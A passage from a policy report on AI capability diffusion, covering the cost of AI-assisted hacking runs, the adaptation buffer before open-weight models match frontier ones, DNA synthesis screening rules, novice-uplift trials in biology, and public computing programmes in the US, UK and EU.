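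AISI's study gives prices per token and per task. A 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. Opus 4.5 therefore cost 71 times as much as DeepSeek per token but 45 times as much per task, probably because DeepSeek used more tokens. Opus 4.6 cost 1.8 times as much as GLM-5.2 per token and 2.5 times as much per task. These comparisons leave out the cost of completing the hardest jobs. GLM-5.2 did not finish the network attack, so it has no price per completed attack to compare.

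List prices per token can also overstate the cost of a run. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens for Opus 4.5, so 100 million tokens should have cost at least $500, but they cost $85. The difference is probably due to a discount for text that a model reads repeatedly during a long run. With the same discount, ten attempts with Mythos Preview would have cost about $4,000, rather than the $25,000 or more that its list prices imply.

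Open models are not always cheaper. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports on a November comparison by A Security, an Israeli company that sells AI security tools. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw in specially built web applications, while five closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. GLM-5.3, also an open model, cost $10.49, slightly more than the cheapest closed model. These figures exclude the cost of finding where to look and of reporting the results. The closed models were from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the comparison gives no figure for Mythos Preview.

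### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, proposed the term "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* for the time between a new AI capability's first appearance and its wide availability. She argued that governments should expect the capability to spread and should use this time to prepare, because preventing the spread indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive control over computing.

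If a defence takes D months to build, the lag is L months, and the government has W months of warning before the first release, then the time without protection is:

exposure = D − L − W

If the result is negative, the exposure is zero. Suppose a defence takes 18 months and the capability spreads in six. If work starts when the first model appears, attackers will have the capability for 12 months before the defence is ready. To avoid this, work has to start a year before anyone demonstrates the danger. The table shows the exposure for several defences with no advance warning. The last column uses the 28-month delay that corresponds to a tenfold cost penalty.

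| Time to build the defence | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 28 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | None | None |
| 18 months | 14 months | 11 months | None |
| 36 months | 32 months | 29 months | 8 months |

A browser maker can often fix a flaw within three months. A hospital group that has to replace old equipment, or a water company that can shut down its control system only once a year, may need longer. The measured lags between frontier and open-weight models are too short for these organisations to rely on, though the lag CNAS expected would have been long enough.

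Thirty days of early access under the June executive order would cut the 12-month exposure to 11 months. If the chip-rental rule stopped half of all renting and delayed followers by five or six months, the exposure would fall further, to five or six months. That delay is doubtful, because ChinaTalk's estimate concerns compute at the end of 2028, and the delay in capability would probably be shorter. Starting the defence six months earlier would have the same effect as the rental rule and is much more certain.

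Publishing a security fix can also help attackers. Firefox's developers publish corrected code before the update reaches users, so an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 such fixes. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, that needed one click from the victim. The thousands of flaws that Anthropic's partners found will therefore require thousands of updates that reach users quickly, because attackers can use a published fix against anyone who has not yet received the update.

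### What governments can do with the time

A government keeps more of the buffer if it learns of a new capability when a developer first measures it. The FRONTIER Act's quarterly reports on internal use would help, but one could arrive halfway through a six-month lag. It would be better to require developers to report specified results within days, such as the first time a model completes a long simulated attack. The report can stay confidential while officials warn the operators most at risk.

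Once an open model's weights are available, public institutes can test it on their own computers without the developer's permission, but testing before then is more useful. AISI and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Their measure of its overall hacking ability relied on a single benchmark because of how Moonshot hosted the model. CAISI published its results on GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were due. Neither test could have prevented a release, but regular tests let governments estimate when the next capability will become widely available and set deadlines for defenders accordingly.

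Defenders who get access to a model first have time to act on the warning. Anthropic's partners had nearly five months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3's weights were due to be released, while Z.ai gave its own partners two weeks. Two weeks can be enough to fix some flaws in actively maintained software, but not to install the fixes across a national health service. Governments can help defenders use this time by paying the maintainers of widely used open-source programs, who often work unpaid, and by requiring operators of critical systems to install urgent updates by a fixed date. AISI points to the basic security measures that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends. These protect against many attacks whichever model attackers use, so there is no reason to wait for a particular capability to appear before adopting them.

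Release conditions could lengthen the buffer for a few dangerous abilities. If a model passes a set level in a hacking test, a law might require its developer to delay publishing the weights for some months, or to publish a version without the specialised hacking training. Z.ai added that training deliberately, so it could presumably have left it out. The condition should lapse once similar models are freely available elsewhere, because the delay would then hurt the developer without protecting anyone.

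Such conditions have limits. Others can add the missing training after release, and Mythos Preview's hacking ability came mostly from general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. American and European governments also have little legal power over a developer in Beijing. Z.ai's voluntary delay nevertheless suggests that some Chinese companies accept the principle, and Baptista and Chen quote an observer who sees open-weight risk management in China "becoming more sophisticated". An agreement on a common testing period would be a modest subject for talks between the American and Chinese governments.

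### The case for open weights

Open weights let researchers examine and change a model directly, and AISI's transparency team depends on them for some of its safety research. A developer could give the weights of a dangerous model only to vetted researchers. This would work for a government institute, but a student or a small laboratory in another country would probably not pass the vetting. For most research, a public model a few months behind the frontier is good enough, so temporarily delaying the release of one dangerous version would do limited harm to research.

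Open models also increase competition. Companies can host them privately, adapt them to their work, and switch providers if prices rise. Low prices from DeepSeek and others put pressure on closed developers. But criminals pay the same low prices, and no provider can cut them off. This is a serious concern for advanced hacking, but it matters very little for translation, accounting or ordinary programming, which make up most of the market.

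The argument for independence grew stronger in June, when an American order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for customers everywhere. According to SCMP's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*, the suspension raised concerns about relying on American AI. Nobody can withdraw a model that a hospital or ministry has already downloaded. Critics can answer that adopting open-weight models replaces dependence on a few American companies with dependence on a few Chinese ones, which may stop publishing or tighten their terms. Moonshot has already attached a custom licence to Kimi K3. A downloaded copy keeps working in either case, so it is a useful reserve even for a government that normally buys access to a better model.

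Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also thinks advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams, not only to those whom a few closed developers select. Anthropic's choice of partners strengthens this argument, since a small bank or a volunteer programmer had no way to join in April. The strongest reply is that attackers can benefit from a strong published model sooner than defenders can. An attacker needs only one working flaw and can use it the same day, whereas a defender has to find many flaws, test each repair and wait for users to install it. Giving small defenders early access to hosted models would meet much of Z.ai's concern without giving attackers the weights.

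### Resilience and non-proliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton University, defend open weights. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue more broadly that governments should put resilience ahead of non-proliferation, or trying to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands. Non-proliferation needs nearly every capable developer to comply, and it becomes harder as training gets cheaper. It also concentrates power in a few companies, whose failure or misuse of that power could then harm everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences at the places attackers target. Email filters and browser protections can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI model wrote it, and defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do.

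The measured lags support Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise, since even a restriction backed by chip controls and private weights has held for only months. The strongest reply to them is that resilience also takes time. Delaying a release by four months would remove four months of exposure for every organisation still installing its defences. Some harms may also have no adequate defence, and a society could not adapt to those at any speed. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply mainly to a permanent system of control over who may build or hold AI, which would need ever more surveillance as costs fell. A short delay for a single tested ability carries much less of that risk.

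A government can therefore accept their priorities and still use limited restrictions. Everyone will probably get the capability, so money and staff should go mainly to defences that will still work when they do. A restriction is worthwhile when a specific defence is under way and the extra months will let people finish it. Without such a plan, society will be no safer when the delay ends. Biological misuse is one of the better opportunities to plan ahead, because an attacker with a capable model still needs physical materials that suppliers can check.

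## Screening of DNA orders as a defence prepared in advance

Many laboratories buy custom DNA from specialised companies, which can refuse a dangerous order whether the design came from a restricted AI model, a downloaded one or a textbook. A government can therefore prepare this defence without knowing which AI developer will lead or how quickly others will catch up.

### What a supplier checks

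A customer sends the supplier a text file with the sequence of chemical letters that the DNA should contain. The supplier builds the molecule and ships it. Researchers use such DNA to develop vaccines, cancer treatments and crops.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how suppliers, including the one he runs, screen these orders. They check the sequence for links to pathogens, toxins and other biological risks. If they find one, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. The customer check matters because a vaccine laboratory can have a good reason to order a sequence that would be suspicious coming from a stranger with no laboratory. Gammack admits that these decisions can be subjective and wants standards that an auditor could apply.

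### Who pays, and why some suppliers don't screen

Suppliers pay for screening. Software does most of the screening, but a well-paid specialist has to spend time on orders that come close to a match, as the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall explained to KPBS (2019). Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, its software flags 1 percent of them, and each flag takes two hours to resolve. The company then needs 2,000 hours of specialist work a year, roughly one full-time employee. If the software flagged only 0.1 percent, it would need 200 hours. The number of false alarms may explain why the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) calls the cost "modest" while Gammack calls screening operationally costly.

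Screening adds proportionally more to the price of an order as DNA gets cheaper, because the cost of screening an order stays about the same. A $5 check adds 1 percent to a $500 order but 10 percent to a $50 one. A supplier that skips the check can charge less and accept orders that others refuse.

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen orders voluntarily. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, estimates that these members hold 80 percent of the world market and infers that about one in five orders goes unscreened. The one-in-five figure is rough because some companies outside the consortium may also screen, and market share is not the same as share of orders.

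Many suppliers want a law for this reason. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA manufacturers in an open letter to Congress, which FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces. Ossoff (2026), a US senator, quotes its warning that the lack of knowledge that has kept biological weapons out of reach may become a much smaller obstacle. The AI companies have little to lose by supporting a law, because the duty would fall on another industry. The manufacturers' support is more significant, although those that already screen would also gain from a law that imposed the same cost on their competitors.

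### The American rules

Private groups began working on screening after researchers made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The federal government later published guidance, but companies did not have to follow it. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research money. Under ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, researchers with federal life-science funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework.

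Suppliers' duties under the framework began on 26 April 2025, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The replacement came 15 months after his deadline. Meanwhile, suppliers faced a stricter standard due on 13 October 2026. Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that, at the start of that month, officials still hadn't issued the guidance they had promised.

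The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in a laboratory) from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

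The 2024 framework relied on suppliers to declare that they complied. Under the new policy, NIST will test them and their screening systems. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The violation can also count against the researcher's institution.

| Measure | Date | Whom it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework | April 2024 | Federally funded researchers and their suppliers | Replaced |
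| National Policy | 5 November 2026 | Federally funded researchers and their suppliers | Phasing in, with full force in October 2027 |
| Senate bill S. 3741 | 29 January 2026 | All suppliers selling to US customers | Not passed |
| House bill H.R. 10197 | 31 August 2026 | DNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce | Not passed |

The policy is official in December 2026, but not all of its duties apply yet. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, so a supplier that serves only those customers has no federal duty to screen. Many suppliers that also serve customers it does cover may screen everyone, since running two systems is awkward, but the policy only encourages this. A future president could also revise the policy without Congress.

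### Bills in Congress and rules elsewhere

The Senate bill, which Republican Tom Cotton introduced with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would close most of this gap. It would have the Commerce Department require all suppliers to screen their orders and customers. It would also create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that the bill provides for audits and for tests in which examiners try to get past the checks. The House bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

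Like the FRONTIER Act, both bills will lapse in early January if they haven't passed. NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined version quickly and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. Even if Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, the law probably wouldn't bind suppliers before 2028. California lawmakers have considered a similar bill, AB 1864. Gammack credits the state for acting but prefers a single federal standard, because customers could get around rules that vary by state.

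Britain's government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and buyers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The proposal imposes no duties until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it, which took more than three years for the AI Act. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening sooner than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers want American customers. This would work best if the rules covered the whole American market, since a supplier with no federally funded buyers risks little by ignoring the current policy.

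### How much AI helps a novice

The strength of the case for screening depends partly on whether AI enables people to do laboratory work they could not do before. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of this question. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

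The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed them, compared with five people in the internet group, who did not have AI (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial gives little evidence on whether AI helped or hindered. The 95 percent interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

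Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have slightly lowered the novices' chances or more than doubled them. The 1.4 applies to a single task, and multiplying it across tasks would exaggerate the effect. For the whole three-task sequence, they estimated a factor of about 1.3 using the same model.

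Participants with AI also made more progress before they failed. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. RAND and the testing organisation SecureBio later analysed the participants' conversations and also found frequent bad advice. Their analysis suggests that a lack of practical skill was not the only thing holding novices back, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

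This is the main reason the trial does not settle the question for later models. A more accurate chatbot might help novices if they fail partly because the chatbot is wrong, but it won't help much if they fail only because they lack hands-on training. Models have improved considerably since mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect in computer-based tests, where access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about four. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that such gains may not carry over to the laboratory, though automation may narrow the difference. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which people still had to keep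 running. GPT-5 helped cut the cost of producing a test protein by about 40 percent, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

### How developers classify their models

AI companies have had to choose safeguards without waiting for better trials. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in biology, a level for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under its AI Safety Level 3, stricter protections it first adopted in 2025 because it could not rule out a similar danger. SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report and called its review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*.

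These classifications are precautions and do not measure how much a model raises the risk of an attack. A company may choose the higher level only because its tests can no longer show that the lower one is safe. The classifications are therefore compatible with Hong and colleagues' results, and give governments a reason to prepare without establishing how large the danger is. They also affect only the company's own products, so OpenAI's filters cannot stop someone from using an open-weight model with similar knowledge. A DNA supplier can refuse an order whichever model the customer used.

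### Whether screening is worth having without the AI risk

Some defences make sense only if AI proves dangerous. A government can test for this by asking whether the measure would pay for itself if AI added no risk at all. Let q be the yearly probability of a serious attack without AI, u the factor by which AI multiplies it, s the share of attacks that the measure prevents, L the damage from one attack and c the yearly cost of the measure. The measure is worthwhile if:

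s × q × u × L > c

The test sets u to 1. Suppose screening costs $100 million a year and prevents 30 percent of attacks, each of which would cause $50 billion in damage. Screening then pays for itself if a serious attack would otherwise occur at least once in 150 years on average. If AI doubled the probability of an attack, a rate of once in 300 years without AI would be enough. Hong and colleagues' 1.4 can't be used as u, because success on a laboratory task is not the same as an attack. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a cheap defence against a very costly event can be worthwhile even if the event is unlikely.

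Attacks can be expensive even when few people die. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and decontaminating postal buildings alone cost more than $200 million, according to the Hindustan Times. The letters did not involve synthetic DNA, so screening would not have prevented them, but they give an idea of the damage a small attack can cause. The synthesis of poliovirus shows that the risk of misuse came two decades before modern chatbots. Screening can also catch dangerous orders placed by accident, and its records can help investigators after an attack.

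Screening therefore probably passes the test, provided that honest researchers can still get DNA quickly. Fist, Khan and colleagues apply a similar test to measures against the automation of AI research in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The main burden on researchers would be delays and paperwork. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* [The United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA], Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects the November policy to create a lot of work for institutions' biosafety officers. A government can limit the burden by approving trusted institutions in advance and setting deadlines for suppliers to resolve flagged orders.

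### The time it takes and what it leaves uncovered

The American policy will take full effect in October 2027, 29 months after Trump ordered it in May 2025. If a government began a similar programme only when a leading developer first demonstrated a dangerous ability, and open-weight models matched that ability seven months later, the adaptation buffer would run out 22 months before the programme was complete. Voluntary screening would provide some protection in the meantime. Officials issued the American policy 15 months after Trump's deadline, so meeting that deadline could have cut the 29 months roughly in half.

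Screening also needs continuing maintenance. In October 2025 researchers reported a flaw in suppliers' screening software. They had already told the companies, which released fixes before the research appeared. This is a good model, but somebody has to pay to find flaws, fix them and test the software afterwards. The November policy makes NIST's work "subject to the availability of funding", and 王 reports that the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy doubts the money is certain. The policy calls for a review at least every four years, which is slow compared with progress in AI. The bill NTI proposes would have officials review the rules every two years.

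Even strong supporters of screening don't regard it as a permanent solution. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* proposes that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and that 90 percent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, adopt the same targets for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. But they accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority. Sentinel Bio is already starting a programme on other biological materials and on laboratories that do research for hire.

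Screening commercial orders cannot stop a government with its own laboratories, and synthetic DNA is only one part of the biological supply chain. Gronvall calls screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Those would also save lives in a natural pandemic, so they could be worth paying for even if nobody attempted an attack.

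## Public computing programmes for research and industry

Useful AI capabilities may stay with the few companies able to afford the largest clusters of chips. Several governments have therefore bought computers, or time on computers owned by others, for universities, small companies and public bodies. Much of the computing capacity they have announced is not yet running.

### What governments have built and promised

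The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a shared service through which researchers apply for computing, data and models that public and private partners provide. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports more than 800 supported projects and over 25 private partners. In September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre, led from San Diego, to turn the pilot into a lasting service, but Congress still hasn't given NAIRR permanent status. NSF is also offering $100 million for up to ten regional hubs. This money pays for coordination and training, while states, universities, companies and donors are expected to supply the computers.

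California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage and has no cluster yet. SB 53, the state's safety law for frontier developers, also provides for a consortium to design a public computing cluster, with a report due by 1 January 2027. The work depends on the state budget. *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026) describes how some Californian colleges have gone ahead with their own data centres and alternatives to ChatGPT while continuing to use commercial providers.

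Britain has moved faster. The first stage of its AI Research Resource (AIRR) received £250 million and included two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge. According to Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, 43 universities ran 414 projects on them. Cambridge has also opened Zenith, which cost about £36 million, according to ServerNews' *В Кембриджском университете запущен AMD-суперкомпьютер Zenith* [AMD supercomputer Zenith launched at the University of Cambridge]. The government has pledged more than £1 billion to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030. In June 2026 it announced £750 million for a national AI supercomputer due that year, including £400 million for chips, according to DSIT's *A decisive shift to power British AI*.

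The European Union buys supercomputers jointly with member states through EuroHPC. By July 2026, EuroHPC had 12 machines and was setting up 19 "AI factories", computing centres for researchers and companies, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026). That month it invited bids for up to seven much larger "gigafactories". Each must have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the strongest existing AI factories, and Germany's research ministry describes sites with over 100,000 of them.

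No EU AI gigafactory exists as of December 2026. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that bidders in one of the two funding categories have until 30 December, and that the Commission will choose winners in early 2027. EuroHPC expects operations to start within 18 months of that decision, which would be by the second half of 2028. This looks optimistic because a data centre in Poland takes about 49 months on average, including 25 for permits and appeals, according to an industry analysis in Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI*.

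| Programme | Intended users | Public money | Running in December 2026 | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US NAIRR | Researchers, teachers and students | $100 million for hubs; no permanent status | Pilot using partners' systems | Operations centre, up to 10 hubs |
| CalCompute | Researchers without large clusters | Depends on state budget | No cluster | Design report due January 2027 |
| UK AIRR and related machines | Universities, smaller companies, public bodies | £250 million at first; over £1 billion for expansion | Isambard-AI, Dawn, Zenith | Twentyfold capacity and a new supercomputer by 2030 |
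| EU AI factories | Researchers, start-ups, smaller companies | Shared by EU and member states | 12 EuroHPC supercomputers | 19 centres in various stages |
| EU gigafactories | Companies, researchers, public bodies | Up to €10 billion of a €30 billion plan | None | Up to seven sites |

Europe's €10 billion is a maximum. If the four medium-sized sites received the smaller EU grant of €500 million each and the three large ones received €1 billion each, the EU would pay €5 billion. National governments would have to contribute at least as much. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, citing Politico, reports that 18 of the 27 had promised about €3 billion by the end of July. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) puts the money actually committed at only about €1 billion.

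### Public and private machines compared

Isambard-AI has "5,500 or so" Nvidia chips, according to Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*. They are about as fast as the H100, which performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation for 90 days, the machine would perform:

5,500 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about four-fifths of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. But such a run would occupy the whole machine for three months, so every other project would have to wait.

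Europe's largest public machine, JUPITER in Germany, probably has about 25,000 chips. This estimate is a quarter of the 100,000 chips in the gigafactory tender, and it assumes that JUPITER is the strongest existing site. Some US national laboratories have larger machines, including El Capitan, but its main purpose is nuclear-weapons research. The table applies the same calculation to several clusters and assumes that every chip runs at the speed of an H100, which understates the capacity of sites with newer chips.

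| Cluster | Chips | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,500 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| JUPITER (estimate) | 25,000 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ |
| EU gigafactory, planned | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Tennessee site used by Anthropic | 220,000 | 6.8 × 10²⁶ |

Training GPT-6 Astra took roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, by a rough estimate. JUPITER would need more than three years to do that much computation, and Isambard-AI more than 14. A gigafactory that opened in 2028 would have about as many chips as the cluster that trained Astra in 2026. Its chips would be newer, but other developers would also have newer chips by then.

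In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, a private site built by xAI, as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. By comparison, Isambard-AI's chips would need about 7 megawatts before cooling if each drew as much power as an H100.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At that rate, they spend about $300 million, the price of Isambard-AI, in under four hours. Europe's €30 billion plan, which will take years to carry out, equals less than three weeks of their spending.

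### How unevenly compute is spread

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of about 500 machines by Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues, found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in its sample, China had 15 percent, and all other countries shared the remaining tenth. Companies' share rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, leaving universities and governments with a fifth. The sample covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers, so the exact shares are uncertain, but errors in coverage are unlikely to reverse such a large difference.

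Isambard-AI gives British researchers one of the world's best public machines, yet its chips are only about 0.04 percent of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026. NSF calls access across the United States "highly uneven", and the regional hubs are partly a response to this. In Europe, nine governments made no financial commitment to the gigafactories. The Dutch government said in March that its budget had no room for the obligations.

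Governments have long lacked good figures on where they stand in computing. The Atlantic Council's *Computing to win* examined 40 national AI strategies and found that, on average, only 1.2 percent of the text concerned compute. One of its two authors worked for Nvidia, which profits when governments buy chips, but the word counts are easy to check.

Newer estimates can also mislead. Salmon describes a study for the British government in which the consultancy Technopolis estimates current UK demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Meeting current demand would take about four million H100s running all year, roughly a quarter of the world's supply in January. Technopolis also estimates that national facilities meet 15 percent of demand, which would be at least 5 billion hours a year, but Isambard-AI can supply only 48 million. The totals seem to be wrong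 or to measure something much broader, so a ministry should not use them to size its next supercomputer.

### What the programmes achieve

Public machines serve academic research better than their other aims. In a May 2026 survey, 87 percent of Isambard-AI's users said they couldn't have done their work without free access. Users may overstate the importance of something they get free, but the scale of the machine makes the claim believable. If 414 projects shared 90 days of its time equally, each would get about 4 × 10²² FLOP, enough to train a language model with 3 billion parameters on about 2 trillion tokens. University teams are using Isambard-AI to develop personalised cancer vaccines and a blood test for early Alzheimer's disease, research that needs far less compute than training a frontier model.

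Independent safety testing needs even less computing power. An institute mostly runs finished models, and even if one copy of GLM-5.3 took 16 of Isambard-AI's chips, the whole machine could run more than 300 copies. Reserving a small share of the machine would be enough for many tests of open-weight models and would let academics check the government's results. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that AISI received an extra £120 million in Britain's autumn 2026 Budget, but neither this money nor public chips guarantee access to closed models.

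The case for supporting national companies is more mixed. About a quarter of Isambard-AI's computing time goes to companies, mostly small and medium-sized ones. One, Cosine, is training a language model partly on British data and plans to offer it to banks, telephone companies and weapons manufacturers early next year. Customers could run it on their own servers, and several British companies are advising on the tasks and security standards it should meet. But a bank can already download a Chinese model, so Cosine has to offer something better suited to British customers. In the evaluation of AIRR that Salmon describes, about two-fifths of users said access had led to new products, services or other innovations. A companion report estimated that every pound of public spending on AI compute returns six pounds. The government commissioned both studies, and because Isambard-AI opened only in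 July 2025, most of that return must be a forecast.

Public machines give a country one form of sovereignty, because it can run a downloaded open-weight model on them if a foreign company withdraws a better one, as Anthropic had to do in June. The substitute wouldn't have to match the best models, since many office tasks don't require them.

Independence from American suppliers is much harder. The EU has signed letters of intent for gigafactory hardware with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American companies, and describes them as part of its trade deal with the United States. A European gigafactory would also need an American licence to rent more than a small cluster to Chinese companies, under the US rule of November 2026 on rented chips. Public ownership therefore lets a country decide who gets computing time, within limits set by the chip supplier's government.

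### Whether a research cloud changes the trend

Scharre wrote in 2024 that a national research cloud could soften the effects of rising training costs but "will not fundamentally alter" the trends behind them. Later evidence supports him. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, said the agency would be "priced out of" the highest end, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. NSF is aiming one level lower. Zegura wants researchers to stay within "shooting distance" of the leaders so they can test ideas that might later work at full scale.

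Even Britain's ambitious expansion of AIRR will probably leave it with a smaller share of the world's AI computing power. Growing twentyfold in five years means growing 1.8-fold a year, while the world's stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If both rates held from 2025 to 2030, AIRR's share would fall by a factor of about 20. If world growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the share would still fall fivefold. To keep its share, a programme would need a budget that grew almost as fast as the leading companies' spending.

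The softening effect is considerable, however, because the access effect also helps public machines. At the rates of algorithmic progress used earlier, training a new model as capable as GPT-4 would take 4 × 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026. Isambard-AI could perform that many operations in two to five days. Universities with the necessary data and engineers could study and retrain models as capable as those that only a few companies could build four years ago. Scharre is right about who leads, but a research cloud can still make a large difference to what everyone else can study.

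### Old chips, idle chips and electricity

Public supercomputers quickly fall behind newer machines. In the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. If the price-performance of chips improves by 40 to 50 percent a year, a machine equal to Isambard-AI will cost roughly £30 million to £42 million in 2030. A government can reduce this loss of value by buying part of its capacity each year instead of waiting for one large purchase. Older chips also remain useful. Nvidia's finance chief said that even the company's previous generations of chips were fully used, though Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so.

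Governments can reduce their dependence on Nvidia more easily than their dependence on the whole chip industry. Zenith uses AMD chips, which gives Cambridge a second supplier. Britain has committed £150 million of the chip budget for its 2030 supercomputer to new designs from start-ups and British companies. This gives these companies a customer before they have a finished product, but some of their chips may be late or perform badly. AMD and Nvidia both rely on TSMC to make their advanced chips, so buying from both offers little protection against a crisis in Taiwan.

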